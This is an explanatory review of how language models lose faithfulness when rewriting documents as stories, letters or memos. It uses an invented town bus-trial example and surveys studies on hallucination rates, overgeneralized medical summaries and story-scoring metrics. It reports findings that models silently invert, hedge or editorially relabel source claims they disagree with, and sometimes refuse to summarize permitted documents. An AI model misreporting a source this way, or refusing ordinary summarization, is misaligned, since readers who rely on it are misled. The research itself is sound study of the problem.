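# Faithfulness loss when language models rewrite documents into other genres

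## What counts as faithful when the genre changes

Genre conversion means rewriting a document, the *source*, as a different kind of text that should still convey what the source contains. A *genre* is a kind of text with its own purpose, audience and conventions. For example, a letter addresses somebody, a story has characters and an ending, and a memo to a committee usually opens with a recommendation. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a lot of genre conversion. People ask them to turn a research paper into a story, a news report into a podcast script, a hospital record into a letter the patient can read, or a case file into a memo that argues for one side.

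*Faithfulness* is agreement between the rewritten text and its source. Almost every rewrite, including a plain summary, loses some of it, if only because a shorter text has to leave things out. So the useful question about genre conversion is whether turning a report into a story loses more faithfulness than summarizing it. The answer depends on what counts as a loss. This is hard to settle because things that would be errors in a summary, such as a scene or a line of dialogue, are often what the person who asked for a story wanted.

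### Faithful and true

Faithfulness differs from *factual accuracy*, which is agreement between a text and the world. A rewrite that repeats a wrong date from its source is faithful but inaccurate. If the model corrects the date without noting the change, the rewrite is accurate but no longer faithful to the source.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real case. They had several systems condense a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system dated the election to 2016. The date was right, but nothing in the article supplied it. (The same summary renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin and had him running for Labour, which was neither faithful nor true.)

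Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, argue that in some tasks a model's only job is to report what a source claims, even when that claim is wrong. Software that extracts notes from a consultation should keep the symptoms the patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge, and a summarizer should pass on a controversial claim as written. Readers can't judge a source if the model has silently corrected it.

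Genre conversion does not fit neatly into the usual division of writing tasks, though. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, sort these tasks into two groups. In summarization or translation, the input already holds everything the output needs, so the output should agree with the input. In story or essay writing, the model has to create content that the input lacks, and they ask only that this content agree with world knowledge or common sense. A model that turns a council report into a story is writing in a form from the second group, but the reader still relies on the story for what the report found. Agreement with the source therefore has to remain the standard, as in the first group, with some allowance for what stories need.

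### How a rewrite can fail

Maynez and colleagues split errors by where the bad material came from. An *intrinsic* error misuses material from the document, while an *extrinsic* error adds material that is not there. This split has shaped most later work, but the meaning of the terms has changed. Li and colleagues, and more recently Alansari and Luqman (2025) in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, keep both terms but define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source.

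The shift in definitions changes how some errors are classified. One system described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely rival, as a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not make clear whether Khan ever held it. The error is intrinsic under the 2020 definition, because the system wrongly combined words from the article, but extrinsic under the later one, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the phrase. Plainer terms avoid this problem. A *contradiction* is a statement in the output that conflicts with the source. An *invented detail* is a checkable statement that the source neither states nor implies.

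In both cases, a reader can point to the offending words. Omission is harder to catch because it leaves no words behind. Researchers measure it by *coverage*, the share of the source's important content that appears in the output. They often check support by *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Maynez and colleagues point out that this check easily goes wrong when used alone, because a system that copies the first sentence of any article gets a perfect score, since the article always entails that sentence.

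A check of names and numbers can miss two further failures. A *change of strength* makes a claim more or less certain, general or causal than it is in the source. Zahraei and colleagues found that models did this when they disagreed with a document, changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". A *shift of emphasis* changes how much weight the output gives to each part of the source, and it can happen even when the source supports every sentence of the output.

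A rewrite can also get the links between statements wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a text on the Ebola vaccine in which scientists sequence the virus's DNA and later run trials. A faulty summary keeps both steps but reverses their order. This is a contradiction in the terms above, and stories have many places where it can occur because they consist largely of links such as *then*, *because* and *so*.

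### One report, four rewrites

The following example is invented. A town named Tarnley tried out free buses, and the council's report on the trial contains ten facts.

1. The council made every bus in the town free for six months, from January to June.
2. Ridership rose 12% compared with the same six months a year earlier.
3. Ridership on evening buses stayed flat throughout the trial.
4. Council staff surveyed 140 riders.
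5. Of these, 63 (45%) said they had replaced at least one car journey with a bus journey.
6. The trial cost 8% more than its budget.
7. Peak-hour buses ran two minutes later, on average, than the year before.
8. Petrol prices in the area rose during the trial.
9. There was no comparison town, so the report's authors could not say how much of the rise free fares caused.
10. The authors made no recommendation on whether to extend the scheme.

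Here are extracts from four rewrites, each about fifty words long. First, a summary:

> Tarnley's buses carried 12% more passengers during a six-month free-fare trial than in the same months a year earlier. The trial ran 8% over budget. Without a comparison town, the authors could not say how much of the rise was caused by free fares. Of 140 riders surveyed, 63 had replaced at least one car journey.

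This summary is decent, but it still departs from the source. It omits the flat evening ridership, the delays, the petrol prices and the absence of a recommendation. It also slightly strengthens one claim by presenting it as fact that 63 riders had replaced a car journey, when the source reports only that they said so.

Next, a story:

> It was raining the morning Maureen Tate got on the number 7 and reached for her purse out of habit. "Put it away, love," said the driver. "Nobody pays now." By June her car had not moved in weeks, and even the late buses, half empty all winter, were filling up.

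Maureen, the rain, the number 7 and the driver's words are invented, but readers of stories expect most of these details. The idle car is more troublesome, because it turns "at least one journey" into something close to giving up driving. The last clause contradicts the source, where evening ridership stayed flat. The story also leaves out nearly everything a councillor would want to know.

A letter to the local paper, in a resident's voice:

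> I was one of the doubters, but six months of free buses have changed my mind. Almost half of this town has left the car at home at least once since January, and we have free fares to thank for it. The scheme went 8% over budget, but I think the money was well spent.

One sentence of the letter contains two changes of strength. It turns 63 of 140 bus riders into "almost half of this town", though most residents may never take a bus, and it asserts a cause that the report says could not be established. The change of heart is an invented detail, and a serious one if a real resident will sign the letter.

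Last, a memo for extending the scheme:

> The council should extend free fares. Ridership during the six-month trial was 12% higher than in the same months a year earlier. In a survey of 140 riders, 63 said they had replaced at least one car journey with a bus journey. The trial ran 8% over budget.

The source supports every factual sentence in the memo. The memo keeps the "said" that the summary dropped, and it contains only one fact fewer than the summary. But the missing fact is that there was no comparison town, which limits what the 12% rise can show. Because the memo omits both this and the petrol prices, it implies that free fares caused the rise. A sentence-by-sentence check would not catch this shift in emphasis.

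### What readers allow

A *licensed departure* is an addition or omission that readers of the genre expect and will not take as a report of the source. Maureen's purse is an example. Researchers have never agreed on how much a rewrite may add. Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no consensus on whether a summary could contain true facts from outside its source. They favoured including such facts when this improved the summary, and gave the example of sports reports, which are duller without some background on the game.

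Truth is a poor test of what a genre allows a writer to add, however, because nobody checks details such as whether it was raining on Maureen. The writer's intention doesn't help much either, because a reader cannot see what was deliberate. Alansari and Luqman separate creativity from error partly because creativity is deliberate, though they concede a grey zone between the two.

Matravers (2022), in *Non-Fictions and Narrative Truths*, cites David Davies's "fidelity constraint", under which reading a narrative as non-fiction means assuming that the writer chose and ordered everything in it with the aim of being faithful to events. A biographer may still use metaphor or exaggeration, because readers know how to turn those into literal claims, but putting one of Samuel Johnson's remarks in the wrong tavern is a fault, because readers will believe it. The working test for a rewrite is then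 whether readers of the new genre would take a passage as a report of the source.

Suppose the story compares the trial to testing a fertilizer on one field in a wet summer. This analogy explains the ninth fact rather well, and no reader will think the council owns a field. Comparing free fares to opening a tap is just as figurative, but it implies that free fares caused the flow of passengers. The story may use figurative language, but it may not add that causal claim.

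If Maureen is a composite of several riders in the survey, readers of a short story will not mind, but readers of a newspaper feature will assume she is a real person. Even in the story, readers may take her habits as typical, so a writer who may invent Maureen still should not invent her idle car.

Readers accept that the wording of dialogue may be invented, but they still learn facts from its content. The driver's line "Nobody pays now" is made up, but it conveys the first fact correctly. If the driver had said "We're carrying twice as many", the number would have misreported the trial, even in invented dialogue.

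Readers expect a memo that argues for extension to be one-sided, so some omissions are fair. Leaving out the two-minute delays is probably fair if another memo argues against extension. An omission that changes what a reported finding means is hard to justify in any genre, and leaving out the comparison town does this. A councillor may discount the memo's enthusiasm and still take the 12% as a finding about free fares, because the memo gives no sign that the report's authors declined to draw that conclusion.

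Labelling a model's commentary helps readers tell it apart from the source. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful when the model reports a claim intact and then adds a separate disclaimer disputing it, but as unfaithful when the model inserts a word like "falsely" into the report itself.

How much a rewrite may change also depends on the source. *StoryLens (2026)*, a paper on rewriting stories to suit a reader's taste, judges a rewritten passage partly by whether it preserves the original's language, main plot, entities and settings. That standard is sensible when the source is fiction, but it would miss a good deal in the Tarnley report, because a rewrite could keep the town, the buses and the order of events while losing every number.

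### Can the facts stay fixed while the form changes?

The argument so far has treated a text's content, which the source either supports or does not, as separate from its form, which can vary. Some theorists of history writing, of whom the American historian Hayden White is the best known, deny that the two can be separated so cleanly. In an essay on narrative and reality, White compared annals, chronicles and full historical narratives, and argued that narrative imposes a plot, an ending and a moral meaning on events that have none of these. *Hayden White and the Burden of History* (Subramani, 2016) quotes his description of historical narratives as "verbal fictions" whose contents are "as much invented as found". The historian plays up some events and suppresses others, and one historian can write as a tragedy what another writes as a comedy.

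The philosopher Louis Mink, as quoted by Matravers, argued that a text can be treated as a string of assertions joined by "and", which is true if and only if each assertion is true. Mink thought this describes a chronicle, whereas the writer of a narrative also claims that its overall shape is true. Anyone who checks a machine-written story by looking up each statement in the source is therefore treating it as a chronicle, and does not check what its overall shape conveys.

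The replies are strong. Noël Carroll argued that narratives can track real causes and background conditions even though people construct them. Andrew Norman argued that selection alone does not distort, because the charge of distortion assumes an ideal of complete, perspective-free history that makes no sense. Kuukkanen notes in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that some philosophers go further and hold that past events already have a causal structure that a good narrative depicts. White himself allowed that nobody would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy. Levisohn (2002), in *Stories about Stories about History*, uses this example against him, replying that the fact of the assassination rules out that plot, given ordinary beliefs about violent early death.

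Engineers often assume that facts can stay fixed in a rewrite and simply instruct the model to preserve them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries (2025)* includes prompts to rewrite a passage as part of a feature article, changing its tone and sentence structure while keeping every factual detail perfectly accurate. *Style transfer*, the research task of changing how a text is written while keeping what it says, rests on the same assumption. The prompts list names, dates and numbers, which are the easy details to keep fixed. The Tarnley finding also includes "could not say how much", which is not a name, date or number.

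In the Tarnley example, each side seems partly right. A writer using only the ten facts could end on the 12% and tell a story of modest success, or end on the overrun and the late buses and tell a cautionary tale. Every sentence in both stories would be accurate, so White and Mink have a point about the limits of checking sentences. But a faithful writer could not tell a story in which free fares fill the buses, because it would contradict the ninth fact, much as Levisohn says. None of this shows that stories must lose more than summaries, since a summary also selects and orders facts and has to end somewhere. Experiments are needed to find out which loses more.

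### The comparison that the question requires

The experiment is simple to describe. Take one source, one model and one length. Ask for a summary and then for a story, changing only the genre in the request. Score both against the source by the same rules and subtract:

excess loss = loss(source, model, length, *story*) − loss(source, model, length, *summary*)

The next step is to average the results over many sources. Each type of failure needs its own subtraction, because a story might contain more invented details than a summary but keep the source's hedges just as well.

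Holding the source fixed matters because some documents are easier to rewrite than others. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. The smallest difference they found was 3.8 percentage points, for a model without safety training, and pairing let them show that even this was unlikely to be chance. *Voice Under Revision (2026)* similarly compares each rewrite with its original, using 2,700 rewrites of 300 personal narratives by three models with three prompts.

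The model has to stay fixed too. Zahraei and colleagues ran their documents again with other output formats in place of a summary. When they asked for near-verbatim extraction of the conclusion, most of the openly available models showed their smallest gap between welcome and unwelcome claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the whole study. The format of the request alone can change faithfulness, then, and the direction depends on the model. (A one-sentence answer or a copied conclusion is not a genre in the sense used here, so this is only a neighbouring result.)

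Length is the condition that experimenters most easily fail to control. One experiment in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News? (2026)* used rewritten versions of genuine entertainment articles. The originals averaged 230.8 words and the rewrites 138.8. Named people, places and organizations survived at a mean rate of 0.52, but the effect of the new style on that loss can't be separated from the effect of cutting the text by 40%. The paper describes the experiment as diagnostic, not as a clean test of style.

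Comparing genres at equal length is fair to stories, even though they must use words on details such as rain and purses. Those details are there because a story was requested, so the facts they displace count as loss caused by the genre. A stronger objection to equal length is that some genres have a natural length. A podcast script may run to thousands of words, and comparing it with a 150-word summary would mix the effects of genre and length, so the control should be a long summary. A second run, with each genre at its usual length, would be more practical because it would show what readers and listeners actually get.

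The prompts for the summary and the story should also match in everything except genre. If only the summary prompt includes a warning to stay accurate, or if the story is for children and the summary is for adults, a difference in faithfulness could come from the warning or the audience rather than the genre.

A study that scores only podcasts can measure how often they contain errors, but it cannot show that the podcast form causes those errors. Researchers usually fall back on comparing the podcast error rate with published rates for summaries. This is much weaker evidence than scoring both genres in the same study, because the sources, models and scoring rules will also differ.

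## How far ordinary summaries depart from their sources

Summaries are the baseline for judging genre conversion, and how often they depart from their sources depends heavily on the kind of loss. On one widely used test, recent models put an unsupported statement into roughly 2% to 11% of their summaries. They broaden the conclusions of medical studies much more often, and they do far worse with documents that contradict what they learned in training.

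### Statements without support

Vectara, an AI company, has ranked models since 2023 by the rate of unsupported statements in their summaries. A separate model trained to detect such statements checks the summaries (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The first version of the ranking used about 1,000 articles. On that set, Vectara's *Why Does DeepSeek R1 Hallucinate So Much* reports a rate of 3.9% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and 14.3% for its successor R1, which reasons at length before answering.

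Awadallah and Mendelevitch's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes a replacement with more than 7,700 articles, including longer and more complex ones. The 2026 figures for it come from second-hand reports. *GPT-5.5 Hallucination Rate*, a blog post on the May 2026 ranking, gives 1.8% as the lowest hallucination rate, 3.1% for OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano and 6.1% for DeepSeek V3. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives March rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these flagship models did worse than some small, cheap ones. DeepSeek V3's rate rose by more than half when the articles got harder, which shows that the rate depends on the documents as well as the model.

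Other evaluations report error rates above and below Vectara's. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites an evaluation of news summaries that found misrepresentations in 15% of those by GPT models and 34% of those by Gemini. Zahraei and colleagues set an easier task, asking for one-sentence summaries of short documents whose central claim the models had no reason to dispute. Between 94.5% and 99.3% of the summaries, depending on the model, reported that claim faithfully. However, the researchers checked only that claim and ignored omissions elsewhere. Vectara's test doesn't measure coverage either, so a summary that omitted half of an article's findings could pass.

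### Conclusions broader than the study's

A summary can overgeneralize a real finding. The Tarnley report found that ridership rose 12% in one town during one trial. The summary "Free fares raise bus ridership" extends that finding to all towns and all times.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this kind of change in strength in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They coded a conclusion as *generalized* if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They coded it as *restricted* if it stayed in the past tense, kept its quantities and only described results.

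Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries, out of 100, that contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
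| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and turned a comparison with a placebo into a general claim about safety.

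The paper expresses most of its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the counts. LLaMA 3.3's odds of a generalized conclusion were 39 times those of the abstracts, which corresponds roughly to a rise from 20 in 100 to 89 in 100. The significance tests also make Claude look slightly better than the counts do. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this work and report no significant difference between its summaries and the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 cases and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, and only the second result was significant. With the plain request, their finding that newer models do worse clearly holds for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, but DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

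Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall. The odds rose in every model given this instruction except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has established why, but Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the effect may resemble people's difficulty in not thinking about a pink elephant when told not to. Setting the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

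As a human control, the study used short summaries of the same 100 articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by specialists for other clinicians. These were not detectably broader than the articles, whereas summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times higher odds of a generalized conclusion than the specialists' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to hype results and might overgeneralize more than the specialists did. They also did not ask the models to write as a press office, so their data don't show whether a promotional genre would make the problem worse.

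The coding rules also count some harmless changes. One abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That change would mislead few readers, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. The counts are best read as a measure of how often models broaden a claim's wording, which is more often than they mislead readers.

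Even so, these rates are high enough that a study of another genre would have to find a still higher rate to show that the genre makes models less faithful. If half of a model's stories about medical papers overstate the finding, its summaries may do so at least as often.

### Documents that contradict the model

Most tests of summaries use uncontroversial sources. Zahraei and colleagues built FaithConflict, a set of 940 paired documents, to measure how models handle sources whose claims they reject. Each pair comes from one template. The *confirming* version states a claim that models accept, for example that infants should sleep on their backs. The *opposing* version states one that models reject, for example that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Both versions present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions.

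The pairs cover dangerous health advice, false science and stereotypes (386 pairs, which the paper calls the safety group), facts and mathematics (248), and contested questions in politics, history and science (306). The researchers gave every document to 22 *checkpoints*, versions of models saved at some stage of training, and asked each for a one-sentence summary. Their measure is the difference between two percentages:

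FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

FaithRate is the share of summaries that report the claim intact, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of confirming claims faithfully and 66.7% of opposing ones, a FaithGap of 32.3 percentage points. This was the largest gap among the 22 models, and the smallest was 3.8 points. Within a model family, larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama-3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

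The average gap varied by subject, from 30.7 points for the safety group to 16.8 for facts and mathematics and almost zero for contested questions. This supports the researchers' explanation that models alter a claim when training has given them a firm view against it.

#### From hedging to silent inversion

Readers may easily notice that a summary is unfaithful, or they may not notice at all. The paper sorts outputs into eight types. The examples below are invented outputs for a document reporting that a study confirmed the Sun orbits the Earth.

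| Type | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial labelling | A study wrongly concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
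| Appended correction | A study found that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Interpretive reframing | This thought experiment imagines a study in which the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

Silent inversion is the worst of these, because the reader comes away with the opposite of what the source states and has no reason to check. FaithGap gives it the same weight as a refusal, which affects how models rank. On opposing documents in the safety group, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim 1.3% of the time, while GPT-4o refused 1.3% of the time and inverted 14.5%. Across all opposing documents, refusals make up more than half of Claude's failures. Claude has the largest gap, but GPT-4o's summaries are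 more likely to mislead a reader who relies on them.

Asking a model to reason before it summarized often made the results worse. Llama-3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. With this prompt, Claude faithfully reported only 10.3% of opposing claims and, oddly, only 42.4% of confirming ones. Its reasoning frequently ended in the conclusion that the document was a fabrication or a parody, even when the claim was true.

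#### How training widens the gap

Developers usually train a chat model in stages after it has learned to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates example answers. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, two open model families, released checkpoints from each training stage, so Zahraei and colleagues could see where the gap appeared. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning, 31.2 after DPO and 31.4 at the end of training. In OLMo-3 7B, it was 5.0, 11.3 and 11.6 points at the same stages. The failures also became harder to see. During DPO, Tulu-3 70B's silent inversions on opposing documents in the safety group rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose from 2.3%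 to 4.9%.

The researchers suspect that models learn from preference data to avoid repeating harmful claims, and then wrongly do the same when summarizing. To test this, they trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety-related examples. After DPO, the gap on the safety group was 40.4 points with those examples and 32.9 without them. The researchers call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these documents, but that is a strong reading of the result, since more than four-fifths of the gap remained without the examples. Removing them also increased the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

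The training signal suggests a broader cause. Zahraei and colleagues took the *reward model* released with Tulu 3, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and used it to score matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% in the safety group, but in only 23.1% of pairs about factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Correcting facts makes sense when a person asks a question, but not when the person wants to know what a document says. The result depends partly on the researchers' use of templated responses. When they used real model outputs, they found no significant preference either way in the safety group.

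#### Real posts

The templates are deliberately written to sound authoritative, so the researchers also tested 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Seven models each summarized between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts unfaithfully. Silent inversion occurred in only two of 4,592 responses, and hedging replaced it. Reasoning before summarizing now helped, reducing the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%.

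The paper treats these rates as a lower bound on how often models alter claims they disagree with. That is hard to accept because the posts have no accurate counterparts for comparison, and summaries of accurate posts might contain some of the same changes. The scoring rules also count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, but "the poster claims" is arguably what a careful summarizer should write when the source is a forum post of about 38 words.

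#### Attempts to fix it

Zahraei and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to instruct fifteen models to report only what the document states and add no knowledge or judgement. GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, but Claude reached only 75.5%, and four models became less faithful. Gemma-3 12B had often reported a document's stereotypes intact and added a disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Even with the instruction, models that improved sometimes reversed a document's claim without saying so. Given a document claiming that any dose of nuclear radiation kills at once, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found consistent evidence "refuting" this.

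A second remedy changed the training. The researchers started from the pre-DPO version of Tulu-3 8B and reran DPO with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred answer was always a faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 6.3 before DPO and 21.6 for the released DPO version, so it still grew, but by much less. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

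They also found a pattern in Gemma-3 27B's internal activity that distinguishes opposing documents from confirming ones. Removing this pattern while the model was running made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful. The test used only 30 hand-picked cases, so it shows that the behaviour can be changed this way but gives little evidence of how reliably.

#### What the gap can be used for

FaithGap is based on claims chosen to provoke a conflict, placed in documents designed to look credible. Few real sources would match these, so it is not an error rate for everyday summaries. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators in all 100 cases they checked, which is reassuring but a small sample. For an ordinary source, the 94.5% to 99.3% on confirming documents is the better baseline. The gap becomes relevant when a source contains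 something a model tends to resist, such as a patient's mistaken account of an illness or one side's weak argument in a lawsuit. A letter or memo based on such a source could distort it for reasons unrelated to genre.

### Changing the format or the reader

Zahraei and colleagues also reran their documents with three other output formats: a one-sentence answer to a question about the study's conclusion, an entailment label (the document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither), and the conclusion extracted in the document's own words. The gap persisted in all three. Across the 19 openly available checkpoints, the average gap for the safety group was 30.6 points with questions and 33.0 with entailment labels.

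All three formats report one claim to someone who asked about it, as a summary does, so none of them is a genre. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a model has to find a character for a story or an argument for a memo.

As a comparison of formats it also has a flaw. The prompts for questions and entailment labels told the model to rely only on the document, while the plain summary prompt did not. Gemma-3 27B's gap was 13.5 points for summaries and 2.5 for questions, but the warning could account for some of that. (It can't be the whole story, because Llama-3.1 8B went the other way, from 7.2 to 19.8.)

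An older experiment comes closer to a change of genre. In *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text*, Pu and Demberg (2023) had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, summarize the same biomedical papers for experts and for lay readers. Each paper already had a human-written summary for each audience.

The study measured faithfulness by comparing the names in each summary, such as people, places and organizations, with the names in the source paper. *Precision* is the share of names in the summary that match the paper, so low precision suggests invented details. *Recall* is the share of the paper's names that the summary includes, a rough measure of coverage.

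| Summary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human, expert | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Human, lay | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, expert | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| ChatGPT, lay | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, expert rewritten as lay, then as expert | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, lay rewritten as expert, then as lay | 0.74 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT's precision, measured by matching names in the summary to names in the source, fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when it wrote for lay readers. Human writers' precision fell by almost the same amount, and ChatGPT's scores did not differ significantly from theirs, so the drop alone is not strong evidence that changing the audience causes invention. The human writers presumably added names to explain the research to outsiders. Some of ChatGPT's additions may have been equally legitimate, but matching names doesn't distinguish helpful explanations from errors.

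The model's clearer weakness was omission. Its recall was well below the human level for both audiences, and recall fell further when Pu and Demberg had ChatGPT rewrite a lay summary for experts and then for lay readers again. Precision barely changed in that test, so the main effect of repeated rewriting was to lose names that the first summary had kept.

ChatGPT also adapted its summaries to their audience less than the human writers did. On a standard 100-point scale of reading ease, its lay summaries scored 7 points higher than its expert ones, while the human versions differed by 29 points. A model that wrote properly for lay readers might be more or less faithful than ChatGPT was.

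In a second experiment, Pu and Demberg had ChatGPT make single sentences more or less formal, a typical style transfer task. They inspected 30 randomly chosen results and judged that about 18% had noticeably changed the meaning. In one example, a person's formal version of a sentence was "She is a poor vocalist", while ChatGPT wrote "She does not possess the ability to sing". ChatGPT kept the topic and the opinion but changed a criticism of her singing into a claim that she can't sing at all. It made this change even though the task didn't call for storytelling or persuasion.

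However, expert and lay summaries share a purpose, and making a sentence more formal does not change its genre. Neither Pu and Demberg nor Zahraei and colleagues asked the same model for both a summary and a story, letter or memo from one source, and Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for summaries. Their results give baseline rates for comparison with other genres, but do not measure how much extra loss a change of genre causes.

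## Scientific papers turned into stories

Language models that turn research papers into stories sometimes invent authors and institutions, and the available tools for catching these errors often flag harmless analogies instead. The main study of science stories included no summaries, so the evidence doesn't show whether such stories are less faithful than summaries. The best evidence on that point comes from an experiment with news articles, in which stories obscured who had done something harmful about six times as often as summaries of the same articles did.

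### From paper to story

Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, describe a two-stage system. A *Splitter* drafts an outline of five titled sections from a scientific paper, and a *Storyteller* then writes the story for a chosen kind of reader. Both use Qwen2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba.

The invented details the researchers found most often when reading the stories were false author names and affiliations. They don't explain why. Perhaps it is because a story needs people who do things, and a paper contains little about its authors beyond their names.

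Before the researchers fine-tuned the model, its stories also had flaws unrelated to factual accuracy. They were full of filler and repetition, and nearly all of them contained pieces of the model's instructions.

### The StoryScore formula

To compare versions of the system, Argese and colleagues combined six measures, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

StoryScore = 0.3*R* + 0.2(*B* + *P*) + 0.1(*T* + *D* + *H*)

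Here *R* stands for ContextRecall, *B* for BERTScore, *P* for PromptCleanliness, *T* for TitleCoverage, *D* for NoRedundancy and *H* for NoHallucination.

The researchers set the weights by hand, adjusting them as they inspected stories, and have not yet tested the total against readers' ratings.

*ContextRecall* is the share of the paper's distinct words, ignoring common ones such as "the", that also appear in the story. Copying jargon raises it and explaining jargon in plain words lowers it, so the largest term in the formula favors stories that are harder for lay readers, even though many of these stories are written for them. It also doesn't measure how the words are combined. In the Tarnley example, the ninth fact is that the authors could not tell how much of the rise free fares caused. The false sentence "Free fares caused the rise" would get full credit because it uses only words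 from that fact.

*BERTScore* matches each word in the story to the word in the paper with the most similar meaning in context, does the same from paper to story, and combines the results. It gives credit for paraphrase, but it also scores vague and repetitive text leniently. The stories full of leaked instructions still averaged 0.780.

The next three measures don't use the paper itself. *PromptCleanliness* checks the story for leftover instructions and computer formatting. *TitleCoverage* compares the story's section titles with the Splitter's outline, so it doesn't penalize a story for following an outline that misrepresents the paper. *NoRedundancy* is 1 minus the most frequent three-word phrase's share of all three-word phrases. A 1,000-word story could use one phrase fifty times and lose only about 0.005 from its total score. These three measures carry 40% of the weight, so a tidy story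 about the wrong paper could score 0.4 from them alone.

*NoHallucination* uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find the people and organizations named in the story. The score is the share of them that spaCy also finds in the paper. The Tarnley story would score 0 because it names one person, Maureen Tate, whom the council's report never mentions. The resident's letter names no person or organization, so this measure would not detect that it credits free fares with an effect the report could not establish.

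A NoHallucination score of 0 lowers the StoryScore by only 0.1. Argese and colleagues kept the weight low because they found no reliable detector, not because they consider invented content a minor fault. Their results show that choosing a system by its StoryScore still gives invented content little weight.

| Measure | Weight | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
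| ContextRecall | 0.3 | 0.390 | 0.472 | +0.025 |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.815 | +0.007 |
| PromptCleanliness | 0.2 | 0.011 | 1.000 | +0.198 |
| TitleCoverage | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| NoRedundancy | 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.903 | +0.001 |
| NoHallucination | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.925 | −0.003 |
| StoryScore | | 0.560 | 0.787 | +0.227 |

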